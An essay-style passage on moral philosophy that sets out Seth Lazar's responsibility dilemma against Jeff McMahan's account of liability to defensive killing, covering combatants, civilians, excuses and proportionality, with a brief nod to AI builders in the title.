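# Lazar's responsibility dilemma: who is liable to be killed in self-defence, from soldiers to builders of frontier AI

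## What makes a person liable to be killed in self-defence

The responsibility dilemma is an argument in moral philosophy about whom people may kill in self-defence and in war. Seth Lazar raised it in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* (2010) as an objection to Jeff McMahan's *Killing in War* (2009). McMahan holds that a person becomes liable to be killed, meaning that she has lost the right not to be killed through her own conduct, when she is morally responsible for an unjustified threat to someone else's life, even if she is not to blame for it. Lazar argues that this standard fails however much responsibility it requires. If slight responsibility is enough, huge numbers of civilians become liable along with the soldiers. If it takes much more, so many soldiers escape liability that nobody could justly fight a real war.

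Philosophers developed the argument for soldiers, but its standards apply to anyone whose choices foreseeably endanger other people, such as a motorist, an arms seller or a company that builds the most capable AI systems. Even if someone is liable, that alone does not permit anyone to harm them.

### Three ways to justify a killing

Everyone starts with a right not to be killed. On McMahan's view, as Lazar sets it out, the right against intentional killing is close to absolute, and a weaker right protects people against being killed collaterally, as a foreseen side effect. War does not suspend either right. McMahan's *Individual Liability in War* treats war as morally continuous with smaller violent conflicts, so the principles of individual self-defence and the defence of others govern each soldier's actions. Any justification for killing must therefore explain why the victim's right does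 not forbid it, and there are three standard explanations.

A victim may have waived the right to life, as a boxer who agrees to a fight waives his right not to be hit by his opponent. Waiver plays little part in what follows.

Something more important may also override a person's right not to be killed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) gives the example of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side-track, where it will kill one workman. If diverting it is permissible, the bystander has a lesser-evil justification. The workman has done nothing to lose his right, so the good must exceed the harm by a wide margin, and those whom the bystander harms can claim compensation. Some philosophers add that they may fight back.

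Liability is the third answer. Suppose a man tries to murder a rival out of jealousy, and the rival can save himself only by throwing a grenade at him. One person dies either way, so no greater good overrides the attacker's right not to be killed. The rival may kill him because doing so would not violate any right the attacker has. The attacker has no grounds for complaint or compensation, and he may not defend himself against the grenade. Philosophers disagree about whether he forfeits a right he had or never had a right covering such circumstances, but for most purposes the difference does not matter.

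Being liable to be killed is different from deserving to die. McMahan (2005) argues in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* that if someone deserves to be killed, there is a reason to kill her even when nobody has to die. Liability gives no such reason. It determines who should bear a harm that somebody has to bear, so it no longer applies once the threat has passed. Jonathan Quong, who has defended a rival account of liability, also separates proportionality in defence from proportionality in punishment and gives desert no role in defence. Christian Barry (2011) points out in *A Challenge to the Reigning Theory of the Just War* that attacking a liable person can still be wrong, for instance because of the harm to third parties, and that people become liable only to particular kinds of harm from particular others.

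### Walzer's soldiers

Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) gave the account of lost rights that McMahan set out to replace. Lazar (2017), in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, finds two arguments in it. The first is that someone who threatens my life cuts himself off from me and from the humanity we share, so I may treat him as a target. The second is that a combatant, by serving in the armed forces, has "allowed himself to be made into a dangerous man". On both arguments, soldiers lose their rights because they are dangerous. This leads to the moral equality of combatants, which means that soldiers on both sides may kill each other, whichever side was right to go to war. Civilians pose no threat, so they keep their rights and neither army may target them. Walzer still thinks that soldiers can commit crimes by the way they fight, but he does not count fighting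 for a bad cause as a crime.

McMahan objects that posing a threat is not enough to make a person liable to be killed. Suppose a murderer is in the middle of killing several people, and a police officer shoots at him because nothing else will stop him. The officer now threatens the murderer's life, but if he kills her in "self-defence", he commits another murder. McMahan calls those who fight for the side that went to war without justification unjust combatants, and their opponents just combatants. A just combatant is to an unjust one roughly what the officer is to the murderer.

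Walzer had conceded the point for ordinary crime. McMahan (2004), in *The Ethics of Killing in War*, quotes Walzer's example of a bank robber who shoots a guard reaching for a gun. The robber is guilty of murder and cannot claim self-defence. Walzer thought war was different because the robber chose to rob the bank, whereas states raise armies by conscription, persuasion and deceit, until the soldier's personal choice "effectively disappears". McMahan thinks this overstates the pressure on most soldiers. His better reply is that even if Walzer were right about the pressure, coercion and ignorance would only be excuses. They may show that we should not blame or punish a soldier for killing, but they do not give him a right to kill, and Walzer needed to show that he had one.

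Another defence, that soldiers consent to the risk when they take up arms, is not much stronger. Barry reports McMahan's answer that accepting a risk of attack is different from agreeing to be attacked, just as people who walk through a dangerous neighbourhood accept a risk without agreeing to be attacked. Surprise attacks raise a separate problem for Walzer's principle. Troops at home in barracks, with no plans for war, threaten nobody, so the principle seems to forbid the opening strike of an unjust war but allow the attackers to kill the same troops a few hours later, once those troops have begun to mobilise.

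Lazar's favourite objection to combatant equality concerns side effects. Everyone agrees that soldiers may kill civilians as a side effect only if the deaths are proportionate to the value of the military objective. An unjust combatant's objective is not worth any innocent deaths, so he cannot meet this condition. Lazar finds McMahan's critique of combatant equality persuasive on its own terms, but disagrees with him about what should replace that principle.

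### From guilt to responsibility

Posing a danger does not seem necessary for liability either. McMahan (1994), in *Innocence, Self-Defense and Killing in War*, imagines enemies who kidnap an innocent man, implant a receiver in his brain and program him to kill you. You can save yourself by killing him, or by killing the enemies one at a time until a survivor says where the controlling device is. Even if the enemies are all helpless invalids who could not hurt you themselves, it is surely better to kill several of them than to kill the man they are using. McMahan concluded that the fundamental distinction is between the morally guilty and the morally innocent, and for a time he tied liability to guilt.

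That made most wars very hard to fight justly. Many unjust combatants are not guilty of anything, because their governments lie to them, because even theorists disagree about what makes a cause just, or because they face terrible penalties if they refuse to fight. Just combatants cannot tell these soldiers from the culpable ones, especially from the air. If it is wrong to kill the innocent ones, the result is contingent pacifism, the view that a just war is possible in principle but that no war we could actually fight would be just.

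McMahan tried several solutions in the 1994 article. He considered arguing that no unjust combatant is wholly innocent, since war is serious enough that people should take real care before joining in, and that even slight guilt can decide the matter against someone whose opponent has none. He gave that up because some soldiers might have a complete excuse. He then suggested that just combatants may presume their opponents are guilty, as any of us may when a stranger attacks. But the presumption fails against an army made up largely of terrorised conscripts, and he thought the Iraqi troops whom American aircraft bombed in the Gulf War were such an army. He closed by listing the problems he had been unable to solve.

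By 2005 McMahan had dropped the requirement of culpability. Lazar attributes the change to the threat of contingent pacifism, and the dates fit, but McMahan also had an argument that did not involve war. An escaped murderer's identical twin, who knows nothing of the escape, has a car breakdown at night and knocks at a house to ask to use the telephone. The terrified householder mistakes him for the murderer and lunges at him with a knife. We would not blame the householder, yet most people think the twin may kill him if that is the only way to survive. If liability requires guilt, the householder is not liable, so something else must explain why the twin may kill him.

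### McMahan's conditions, one at a time

On the responsibility account, a person is liable to be killed if she is morally responsible for an objectively unjustified threat. Lazar gives three conditions for this responsibility. She must be a responsible agent, with some physical and psychological self-control and the capacity for rational choice; she must have made a voluntary choice; and that choice must have foreseeably contributed to the threat. Someone who meets all three has agent-responsibility, a minimal form of moral responsibility that does not by itself imply blame. She is culpable if she is also to blame, with no excuse such as duress or a reasonable mistake. For McMahan, agent-responsibility is enough to make a person liable.

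Some people who threaten others are not responsible for the threat, and so are not liable to be killed. If a villain pushes a fat man off a cliff and he will crush you unless you impale him on your umbrella, the falling man is not liable, because he is not acting at all. Or a villain may have rigged a stranger's phone so that pressing "send" will set off a bomb beside you. The stranger chooses to press the button, but he is not liable either, because he could not have foreseen that this would kill you. As Lazar notes, the foreseeability test in *Killing in War* is easy to meet, because a person escapes responsibility on this ground only if she could not have known that she risked contributing to the threat.

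Contribution is harder to define. McMahan does not require that the liable person be the attacker. He thinks an official who supplies sophistical legal arguments for torture can be liable to proportionate harm if that harm would save an innocent prisoner from being tortured by someone else. But he thinks a murderer's mother is not liable, even though any parent could foresee a minute chance of raising a murderer, because her having a child is not the right sort of cause of what her son later does. He declines to say what the right sorts are, so anyone who applies his account to people far back in a causal chain has to work that out.

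The threat must also be objectively unjustified, meaning that it would harm someone who is not liable to that harm and whose rights are not outweighed. The threatener's reasonable beliefs do not affect whether the threat is justified, which is why the householder is liable. But a person who acts with objective justification cannot lose her rights by doing so. McMahan's example is a pilot in a just war who bombs a military target knowing that the blast will kill a proportionate number of civilians across the border in a neutral country. Neither the pilot nor the civilians are liable. It is hard to find a better answer than McMahan's odd conclusion that the civilians may shoot at the pilot to save themselves, that he may defend himself against them, and that outsiders should not intervene on either side.

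Necessity is one of two limits on what others may do to a liable person. It forbids harming her if a less harmful means would avert the threat as well. Harm to a liable person counts for less in this comparison. McMahan argues that a victim should break the arm of the person threatening him rather than do a smaller harm to an innocent bystander, because the threatener is liable to the broken arm and the bystander is liable to nothing. McMahan also makes necessity a condition of liability, so nobody is liable to harm that is not needed. Critics reply that this protects attackers too much. If a gunman chases you to a cliff edge and you are wearing a parachute, then on McMahan's view he is not liable to be shot, because you could jump, and it seems he may shoot back if you fire instead.

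Narrow proportionality limits the harm that may be done to a liable person, according to the threat averted and her degree of responsibility for it. You may not use a flamethrower on someone who is about to slap you, even if nothing milder would stop her. Harm to people who are not liable falls under a separate and much stricter test, wide proportionality. Whether the limit should depend on responsibility is controversial. Quong imagines two muggers who threaten the same violence, one of them partly excused because others mildly coerced him. It seems wrong to say that a victim may use more force against the uncoerced mugger, and Quong infers that the importance of the threatened right sets the limit. McMahan can answer that mild coercion is a small excuse and should make only a small difference, but the example does show that the link between responsibility and permissible force is not obvious.

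### The driver, the gunsmith and the vase

In an example of McMahan's, a man who keeps his car in good order and always drives carefully loses control of it through freak bad luck. The car veers towards a pedestrian, who will die unless she blows it up with an explosive device, killing him. Although the driver has been neither reckless nor negligent, McMahan thinks he is liable to be killed, because he chose to drive for his own purposes, knowing that this carried a tiny risk to others, and the risk has come true.

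McMahan admits that this is a difference of "comparatively slight moral significance". The pedestrian could have stayed at home too. The slight difference is decisive because the harm is indivisible. One of them must die, and it is fairer that it be the person who chose to impose the risk. The verdict changes when the parties can share the harm. If the pedestrian could save herself by a defence that left her with a minor injury and the driver hurt but alive, she might be obliged to accept the injury, and might wrong him by killing him instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the same idea through McMahan's later work, where the most responsible of several people bears all of an indivisible harm, even if they are only slightly more responsible than the others.

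McMahan holds that an ambulance driver on the way to an accident is liable on the same terms as someone driving to the shops, since neither has an objective justification for running over a pedestrian, and he could find no principled way to draw a line between errands. If a car veers out of control towards another motorist instead, both motorists have imposed the same risk on each other, but only the driver of that car is liable, because taking a risk makes someone liable only if it results in a threat.

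McMahan does not offer any of this as proof. He says most people's intuitions about the driver are weak, so the case cannot test a theory and we need a theory to guide us in judging it. That is reasonable for a single road accident, but it leaves the driver's liability depending almost entirely on the fairness argument. Lazar had already disputed in 2009 whether merely taking a permissible risk can carry so much weight.

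Lazar uses the example of a gunsmith to show how far agent-responsibility extends beyond the attacker. A man loses his job, blames his former boss and buys a gun from a gunsmith, who sells it legally and has no idea what he intends. He then attacks the boss. Unlike the attacker, the gunsmith is blameless. But she is a responsible agent who voluntarily contributed to the attack, and everyone knows that buyers sometimes misuse guns, so she is agent-responsible for it. If the boss could save himself only by killing her, say by using her as a shield, McMahan's account seems to permit it. Lazar finds this counterintuitive, and most readers will probably agree. Her sales to hundreds of harmless customers would not exempt her, because the driver also makes hundreds of harmless journeys.

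The vase case shows how narrow proportionality applies to lesser harms. A thief is about to steal a precious vase, and its owner can try to stop him in four ways. She can break a bottle over his head, which is certain to work and leaves her unharmed. She can tackle him, which is also certain to work and hurts him less, but bruises her. She can kick him in the shins, which hurts him least and leaves her unharmed, but may fail. Or she can grab for the vase, knowing that this will knock a bottle onto his head as hard as if she had hit him with it.

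Necessity alone does not settle whether she may use force that is certain to succeed or only force that will probably succeed. On McMahan's account, that depends on whether the thief is culpable. If he is, she may use the bottle. If he is merely agent-responsible (perhaps he reasonably believes the vase is his), she should choose the kick over the bottle and accept some chance of losing the vase. If the choice is between the bottle and the tackle, she should tackle him and accept the bruises, though she need not accept serious harm for his sake. If she can only grab or use the bottle, she may have to grab, since intentional harm is morally more serious than the same harm as a side effect. She may not use gratuitous violence even against a culpable thief, so if the kick were as sure to work as the bottle, she would have to kick him instead.

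The pedestrian cannot save himself with less force, so even a driver who is barely responsible can be liable to death. McMahan takes the unjust combatant to be in a similar position. He may be mistaken in good faith, and less liable than a comrade who knows the war is wrong, but when a just combatant must either kill him or fail to stop him, agent-responsibility is enough to make him liable to be killed. In *Killing in War*, McMahan concluded that just combatants may intentionally kill almost all unjust combatants and very few, if any, of the civilians on the same side. Lazar's dilemma begins with the suspicion that a threshold of responsibility low enough to make almost all unjust combatants liable would also make more than a few civilians liable.

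## Lazar's dilemma: soldiers and civilians on the unjust side

McMahan concludes that almost all unjust combatants are liable to be killed in war and almost all civilians are not. Lazar argues that these two claims conflict, because each depends on a different standard of responsibility.

Each half of the dilemma corresponds to an objection McMahan had known about for years. The contingent pacifist objection, which he already faced in 1994, is that just combatants should not fight if some of their enemies are not liable and they cannot tell which. The total war objection is that nearly everyone in a modern state contributes something to what the government can do, so if slight responsibility is enough to make someone liable, few people besides children escape liability.

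### The argument step by step

Lazar does not number his premises, but the argument of his 2010 article comes to this:

1. A war is just only if the people whom its soldiers kill intentionally are liable to be killed. The right against intentional killing is so strong that the good a war achieves will hardly ever override it.
2. On the responsibility account, people on the unjust side are liable only if their responsibility for its unjustified threats reaches the liability bar.
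3. Many unjust combatants are only slightly responsible for those threats, and many civilians on the same side are responsible to the same degree.
4. Soldiers in battle cannot find out how responsible an enemy is.
5. If the bar is high, many unjust combatants fall below it, and just combatants cannot avoid killing them intentionally. No real war can then be just.
6. If the bar is low enough to make those combatants liable, it makes many civilians liable too, and just combatants may kill them whenever that serves victory at a lower cost to people who are not liable.
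7. So the responsibility account leads either to contingent pacifism or to something close to total war.

Most of the dispute concerns the third premise, which Lazar later named the Overlap Hypothesis. Frowe (2018), in *Symposium on Seth Lazar's Sparing Civilians*, points out that it holds wherever the bar for liability is set. Setting the bar somewhere in the middle is therefore not an easy compromise, because some soldiers would still fall below it and nobody could identify them, while some civilians would still be above it.

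Lazar does not believe that agent-responsibility is enough to make anyone liable to be killed, but here he sets aside his 2009 objections and grants McMahan's account of liability. He asks whether McMahan's answers to two objections are consistent. To avoid pacifism, McMahan says that a very slight difference in responsibility can decide who must die when the stakes are high. To avoid total war, he says that most civilians are not responsible enough for killing them to be proportionate, and that killing them would be ineffective anyway. These answers are in tension because the first sets a low bar for responsibility and the second a high one.

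McMahan also resists pacifism by claiming that the overwhelming majority of unjust combatants are culpable to some degree, so just combatants may presume that all of them are. Lazar finds it odd that McMahan makes this claim, because if agent-responsibility is sufficient for liability, it should not matter whether soldiers have excuses. He also thinks the presumption repeats the mistake that McMahan finds in Walzer. McMahan objected to treating all combatants alike regardless of what each had done, but he now treats all unjust combatants alike.

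### Soldiers who contribute little

Lazar thinks the size of a person's contribution to the threat is a weak basis for distinguishing soldiers from civilians, because nobody has explained how to measure a contribution or how its size affects a person's responsibility. He also argues that many soldiers add very little either to micro-threats, which endanger particular people, or to the macro-threat that one state poses to another.

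A Nimitz-class aircraft carrier has a crew of more than 5,500 but only sixty to eighty aircraft and about ten principal armaments. Only a small part of the crew can be directly responsible for a threat to any particular person, and the rest keep the ship running. Armies likewise depend on cooks, medics, mechanics and engineers. Some soldiers are not contributing to any immediate threat when the enemy attacks them, such as reservists who have not reached the front, a company going home after its tour, or men asleep in barracks. Military lawyers are even supposed to restrain the fighting.

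Lazar also argues that many soldiers who could fight do not, out of fear, disgust, principle or ineptitude. He cites S.L.A. Marshall, a US Army historian who claimed in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that most riflemen in the Second World War never fired their weapons in battle. Lazar writes that only 15 to 25 percent of Allied soldiers in a position to fire did so. In 2010 he notes that Marshall's methods have drawn criticism, but holds that other writers corroborate the basic finding. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *War*, he repeats the figure without mentioning the criticism.

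The figure deserves less trust than that. Marshall claimed to have interviewed more than 600 rifle companies, each as a whole and soon after it had fought. The military historian Robert Engen, following an earlier critic, Roger Spiller, notes that by Marshall's own estimate of how long an interview took, this would have kept him busy well after the war ended. Spiller also found that none of Marshall's surviving notes show him asking soldiers whether they had fired, according to an article on HistoryNet.

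In *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, Chambers (2003) published an interview with Frank Brennan, who as a young officer had escorted Marshall to front-line interviews in Korea in 1953. Brennan remembered Marshall asking open-ended questions and taking a few cryptic notes. Firing came up now and then, but Marshall did not press the subject. When Brennan asked whether the percentages in the book could be supported, Marshall assured him that they could, though Brennan was not sure he had ever received a definite answer. Chambers concluded that the Second World War figure "was probably a guess". Brennan's memories prove little alone, because he was recalling a few occasions in a different war fifty years later, but they are consistent with the state of Marshall's notes.

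Research on other armies also counts against Marshall. Between June 1944 and May 1945, British and Canadian technical staff studied how infantrymen used their weapons in more than 100 rifle companies in north-west Europe, interviewing private soldiers as well as officers. According to Engen's *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (2011), they do not seem to have found any widespread failure to take part in battle. Engen concedes that the lack of any mention in a report is not positive evidence that soldiers took part, but these staff were as well placed as Marshall to notice such a failure. When Canadian officers commented on the volume of small-arms fire, they usually complained that there was too much. In *Canadians under fire*, Engen draws on questionnaires from more than 150 Canadian infantry officers and rejects Marshall's theory of Allied non-participation altogether. There is some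 independent evidence that non-firing worried American commanders at times, so Marshall may have exaggerated a real problem.

Even if Marshall was right about one war, his figure does not describe soldiers in general. He reported that more than half of American front-line infantrymen fired in Korea, and another HistoryNet article records his finding that in Vietnam the share was often close to 100 percent. The corroboration Lazar cites is also less independent than it looks. Engen points out that Dave Grossman's work on the aversion to killing, one of Lazar's main sources, relies on Marshall's numbers.

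Lazar does not discuss a further difficulty. Marshall rarely stayed with a company for more than a few days, so he could not know whether the same men held their fire every time or different men did so in each action. Some of them had orders or training to wait until the enemy was close. A rifleman who waits in ambush contributes to the threat as much as the man beside him who has started shooting. The argument would be better without Marshall. The cooks and the carrier crew show that many combatants contribute little, and nobody disputes that such people exist.

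On two replies, even these soldiers count as threats. Cécile Fabre and Helen Frowe suggested to Lazar that an ineffective soldier contributes by being present, because he draws fire away from his more dangerous comrades. Lazar answers that he draws fire only because just combatants shoot at him, so this contribution cannot be what entitles them to shoot. Nearby civilians would contribute in the same way. The other reply is that unjust combatants are responsible for making just combatants believe that they are dangerous. Lazar objects that McMahan does not defend this ground of liability in *Killing in War*, and that both soldiers made voluntary choices that led to the encounter. The reply would distinguish the two soldiers only if one of them were to blame for the encounter, which depends on whether they have excuses.

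### Soldiers with an excuse

McMahan spends more than a quarter of *Killing in War* arguing that unjust combatants have weaker excuses than people suppose, because he needs nearly all of them to be culpable. A non-negligible number of minimally responsible soldiers in most wars would be enough for Lazar's argument, even if most unjust combatants were blameworthy, since just combatants cannot tell which enemies are minimally responsible.

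One excuse is duress, to which McMahan replies that liberal democracies do not punish soldiers harshly for refusing to fight in a particular war. That may be true, but the people democracies fight usually serve much less liberal states. In both Gulf Wars, Iraqi conscripts faced the death penalty for desertion.

Lazar is more interested in epistemic excuses. A soldier has one if he mistakenly but blamelessly believes that his cause is just. Whether he is to blame depends on how strong his evidence is and how strong we can fairly require it to be. McMahan sets a high standard, because a mistaken soldier kills people who are not liable to be killed. Lazar thinks McMahan ignores many considerations that should lower it.

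It is hard to judge whether a war is just, partly because the moral principles are disputed. People agree on the clearest cases, but real wars are usually not among them. Philosophers dispute when an attack is too trivial to justify a war of defence, how bad abuses must be before other states may intervene, and how to weigh the many harms and goods that determine proportionality. It is hard to expect the average nineteen-year-old soldier to settle questions that philosophers still dispute.

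Soldiers may also be unable to learn the facts. A government could secretly provoke the enemy into attacking, choose a disproportionate strategy, pass over alternatives to war, fight for resources while claiming some better aim, or conceal intelligence that the war is unwinnable. Each of these would violate a standard condition for a just war, and people outside the government might not know. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, since intelligence services have to protect their sources. Governments also produce propaganda, and soldiers are used to trusting them. Some facts nobody can know in advance, because whether a war is proportionate depends partly on how it turns out. A soldier who later learns that the war has become disproportionate can stop fighting, but until then he has an excuse.

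A belief in the moral equality of combatants can excuse a soldier. If he thinks he may fight regardless of which side is right, he has little reason to investigate his country's cause. McMahan himself thinks this belief is widespread, though Lazar notes that other writers doubt that it is. If McMahan is right, most soldiers learn the belief in training and share it with their society, while the alternative is "a marginal position they would encounter only in philosophy departments", so it is hard to call them negligent for not having found it.

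The last consideration is reasonable partiality. In Lazar's view, we excuse people because morality can be too demanding, and it would be hypocritical to blame others for what any person of reasonable firmness would have done. War often endangers a soldier's family and friends even when his side is in the wrong. Lazar believes that Georgia provoked Russia's attack in 2008 and so fought unjustly, but the Russian response killed many Georgian soldiers and civilians. He argues that people in that position need less certainty that their cause is just to be fully excused for fighting.

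Lazar thinks partiality excuses only soldiers who are uncertain whether their cause is just and so risk doing wrong. Those who know it is unjust are culpable if they fight, whatever happens to their families. He accepts that opposing an obviously unjust war is the best way to protect one's family, but the injustice is not obvious in the cases he is discussing. If both sides are fighting unjustly, which McMahan thinks is common, working for one's own country's defeat may be a bad idea.

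### The risks of fighting and of refusing

McMahan's most important reply is that fighting is morally riskier than refusing. A soldier who fights in an unjust war may intentionally kill innocent people and help an unjust cause succeed. A soldier who refuses to fight in a just war lets some innocent people die and fails to help a good cause, which is less serious. So a soldier should fight only if he is quite certain that his cause is just. If this is right, the doubts Lazar describes are reasons not to fight and do little to excuse those who do.

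Lazar first denies that the difference between intending and foreseeing, or between acting and failing to act, separates the two mistakes. Neither soldier means to serve injustice, since each has misjudged the war, and fighting and refusing both involve many actions and omissions. This answer is not convincing about the killing itself, because the mistaken soldier who fights intends to kill the people he shoots, while the mistaken refuser intends nobody's death. Lazar himself relies on this ordinary understanding of intention when he responds to another of McMahan's replies.

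His second answer is better. If I have a strong duty to protect someone and she dies because I fail to do so, my failure may be almost as wrong as killing her. Soldiers have such duties because of their contracts, their roles, and their ties to family and compatriots. Lazar claims that if the risk of killing innocent people raises the certainty a soldier needs before fighting, the risk of failing to protect people should lower it. He does not claim that the duty to protect outweighs the duty not to kill innocent people. The same point answers McMahan's suggestion that the losses from not fighting a just war are merely prudential. A valuable political community may be overrun, or a genocide may continue unopposed, and those are moral losses. Less is also at stake in some unjust wars, since a state with limited aims can withdraw and pay reparations when it finds out that it was wrong.

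McMahan also argues that a soldier who stays at home does little harm, because a just cause never lacks people ready to fight for it. But even the Second World War required conscription, and no state intervened to stop the genocide in Rwanda. Lazar argues that if every potential soldier followed McMahan's advice, only obviously just wars would be fought. One might answer that if people in every country followed it, no unjust wars would begin and nobody would need to fight just ones. But conscientious people can misunderstand each other, and a theory of just war should deal with a world in which some people do wrong.

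A high standard of certainty would also apply to just combatants, since they face the same secrecy and confusion. Many of them would have to refuse to fight, so the reply would bring McMahan closer to the pacifism he is trying to avoid.

### What soldiers cannot know

If the bar for liability is high, a just combatant must work out which enemies meet it. To do that, he would have to know each enemy's history, why he decided to fight, what he contributed to a particular threat, whether he was capable of responsible choice, and what he believed and intended. In close combat there is barely time to see whether someone is hostile. Artillery crews and pilots aim at coordinates and never see the people they kill. Lazar quotes the journalist Michael Herr, who spent nights at Khe Sanh in Vietnam waiting for an attack in which "credentials would not be examined". The higher the bar, the more non-liable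 enemies there are to identify, and the more a soldier needs to know about each of them.

Whether an enemy soldier is liable to be killed depends on how responsible she is for the threat she poses to me, which may depend on what she knows about my responsibility for the threat I pose to her. If she is not responsible enough to be liable, then my threat to her is, other things equal, unjustified, and this affects whether I am liable in turn. A more demanding theory of liability is harder for both of us to apply, so it gives us both better excuses.

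Lazar turns this into a paradox:

1. Soldiers cannot discriminate between liable and non-liable enemies, because war does not give them the information.
2. Many enemy soldiers are not liable, because they are not responsible enough for the threats they pose.
3. Anyone who knows both of these things and still chooses to kill is choosing to kill indiscriminately.
4. Anyone who makes that choice bears full responsibility for the threats he poses, which makes him liable.
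5. So a soldier can easily tell which of his enemies are liable after all.

If everyone who chooses to fight is liable, then soldiers can discriminate between people who are liable and people who are not, contrary to the argument's starting premise. It is also false, in that case, that many soldiers are not liable. Lazar does not try to resolve the contradiction. He says only that if it does not give soldiers a further excuse, we should at least pity anyone who has to reason like this under fire.

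The paradox applies only to soldiers who know that many of their enemies are not liable and that they cannot tell which ones are. According to Lazar's argument about the moral equality of combatants, most soldiers have never thought about the matter. But if McMahan's theory became common knowledge, the paradox would apply to far more of them. It would also apply to just combatants, since they too choose to kill without being able to discriminate. Both sides would then be liable, which is a version of the combatant equality that McMahan set out to refute.

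Lazar credits McMahan and Victor Tadros with suggesting one more way to avoid pacifism. They propose that a just combatant intends to kill an enemy only if the enemy is liable. If the enemy turns out not to be liable, his death is a side effect, and the good of winning the war can justify it as it can justify the deaths of civilians near a military target.

Lazar gives three reasons for rejecting this. First, it relies on a description of the soldier's intention chosen to reach the verdict we already want. Second, it makes the soldier's mistake part of his justification, although McMahan holds elsewhere that mistakes of fact can only excuse. Third, a soldier who aims at a man's head and pulls the trigger intends to kill him, whatever we later learn about the man. McMahan himself recognised in 1994 that a justification for attacking an army with innocent members would, other things equal,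 also justify attacking certain civilian populations. So if he accepted this solution, he would also face the total war objection.

### Civilians under a low bar

The alternative is to lower the bar until cooks, reluctant conscripts and misled volunteers are all liable. Lazar then asks which civilians have contributed as much as these soldiers. Some contribute directly, by paying the taxes that fund the war, making what the army needs, voting, giving the war legitimacy by supporting it, or raising and encouraging the people who fight. Others contributed years earlier by helping to build a strong state. A mathematics teacher may have taught a pupil the skills he later needs as a gunner. Lazar cites figures in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy showing that as much as 25 percent of the population in modern industrialised countries works in war-related industries.

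Each of these contributions is small, and the war would go on without any one of them. The same is true of the contributions of most of the carrier's crew. The civilians meet McMahan's conditions for agent-responsibility if they are responsible agents who acted voluntarily and could have foreseen that they might be helping an unjust war.

McMahan can answer some of the cases on Lazar's list more easily than others. He already denies that a murderer's mother is responsible in the relevant way for what her son does, so he can say the same of a soldier's mother, and perhaps of the teacher. It would be much harder to say it of munitions workers, or of voters who elect a government because it promises the war. McMahan concedes in *Killing in War* that many civilians are complicit in their country's war and that most of these share some responsibility for it. To protect them, he needs an argument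 that their responsibility does not make them liable to be killed.

Liability theories have a related difficulty when applied to those fighting on the unjust side. Parry's (2020) review, *Seth Lazar, Sparing Civilians*, explains that unjust combatants who consider only liability have no reason to attack soldiers rather than civilians. Everyone they might kill is innocent, since none of them is responsible for an unjustified threat. Most people think it is worse for an unjust army to kill civilians than soldiers, and a theory based only on liability cannot explain why.

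### Narrow proportionality and the prison guards

McMahan protects civilians mainly by appealing to narrow proportionality. He argues that most of them bear so little responsibility that killing them would be disproportionate. Lazar replies that the conventional view of self-defence compares the defensive harm only with the threatened harm, and that McMahan added responsibility to the comparison to protect civilians. The addition would protect them only if McMahan judged them more leniently than soldiers.

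Lazar argues that McMahan holds soldiers and civilians to different standards. McMahan examines soldiers' excuses severely but hardly asks whether civilians need any. He dismisses the objection that many soldiers contribute little, yet says that civilians are not causally involved. He writes that people are in general liable to be killed to prevent a wrong only if they are highly responsible for it, but for soldiers a small contribution is enough, even without blame. He even allows a state to strike first against soldiers who know nothing of their government's secret plan to attack it. Those soldiers are blameless and have not yet contributed to anything, while many civilians have. McMahan also cites the great importance of defeating an unjust enemy to explain why killing barely responsible soldiers is proportionate, but doesn't mention it when he discusses civilians.

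If we apply one standard to everyone, civilians lose most of their protection from being killed. McMahan's driver is liable because someone must die, and it is fairer that the person who took the risk dies. Civilians who pay for an unjust war have also taken a risk, so when just combatants would otherwise die, the same reasoning makes it fairer that those civilians die instead. Lazar thinks that anyone who rejects this conclusion should also reject the reasoning about the driver.

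Narrow proportionality might still limit how many barely responsible people one may kill. McMahan imagines a rescuer who can free an unjustly held prisoner only by killing guards who are minimally responsible. Killing one guard might be proportionate. But if the rescuer must kill many guards, each death contributes only a little to the rescue, and McMahan thinks it may be disproportionate to kill any of them. In war, this limit could forbid the mass killing of civilians even if each would have been liable on his own.

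Lazar answers with a variation in which a single guard stands outside a labyrinth. The rescuer must kill him to get in, and then faces a long and difficult search for the prisoner. Killing the guard is again only a small part of the rescue, but this does not seem to protect him, because the rescuer cannot save the prisoner without it. So we should consider the whole harm that killing him is necessary to avert. McMahan's principle would also let wrongdoers protect themselves by recruiting a large enough gang. If the prisoner faces execution tomorrow, we should ask for each guard whether it is fairer that he or the prisoner die, and adding guards does not change the answer.

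The labyrinth shows that a small contribution to a rescue does not exempt someone. It may not settle the case of a hundred guards, because many people will still think that a hundred barely responsible men should not die for one prisoner. Lazar allows that a rescue could do too much harm to be justified all things considered, and says that this does not affect each guard's liability. On McMahan's accounting, however, harm to liable people does not count against a defensive act, so it is hard to see what harm would count against the rescue. Either way, the principle would protect barely responsible soldiers as much as barely responsible civilians, and McMahan needs to protect only the civilians.

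McMahan also applies narrow proportionality to war, comparing an allied force in the first Gulf War facing Iraq's Republican Guard with the same force facing a battalion of conscripts. The conscripts are less responsible, so the allies should accept more risk to spare them, for example by encouraging them to surrender, much as the owner of the vase should accept bruises to spare a thief who is not culpable. Perhaps soldiers should accept still more risk to spare civilians.

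Lazar thinks the vase is a poor model, because its owner accepts a small injury while a soldier accepts a chance of death. If ten soldiers each accept a 30 percent chance of being killed, we should expect three of them to die, and those three will suffer the full harm of death rather than a small share of it. McMahan's theory then requires comparing soldiers who are not liable at all with civilians who are slightly responsible. Since one group must die, even a slight difference is supposed to be decisive, and it counts against the civilians.

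### Whether attacks on civilians work

McMahan also protects civilians by arguing that attacking people who pose no threat is generally not an effective way to win a just war. One difficulty is what "effective" means. If an attack is effective whenever it contributes to victory, many attacks on civilians qualify, since a state in chaos cannot fight. Lazar mentions the atomic bombing of Japan and the blockade of Germany in the First World War. If an attack has to be indispensable, hardly any tactic qualifies, because there is usually more than one way to win. Lazar adopts the reading that helps McMahan most, which is that an attack is justified on this ground if it is the way of winning that causes the least suffering to people who are not liable.

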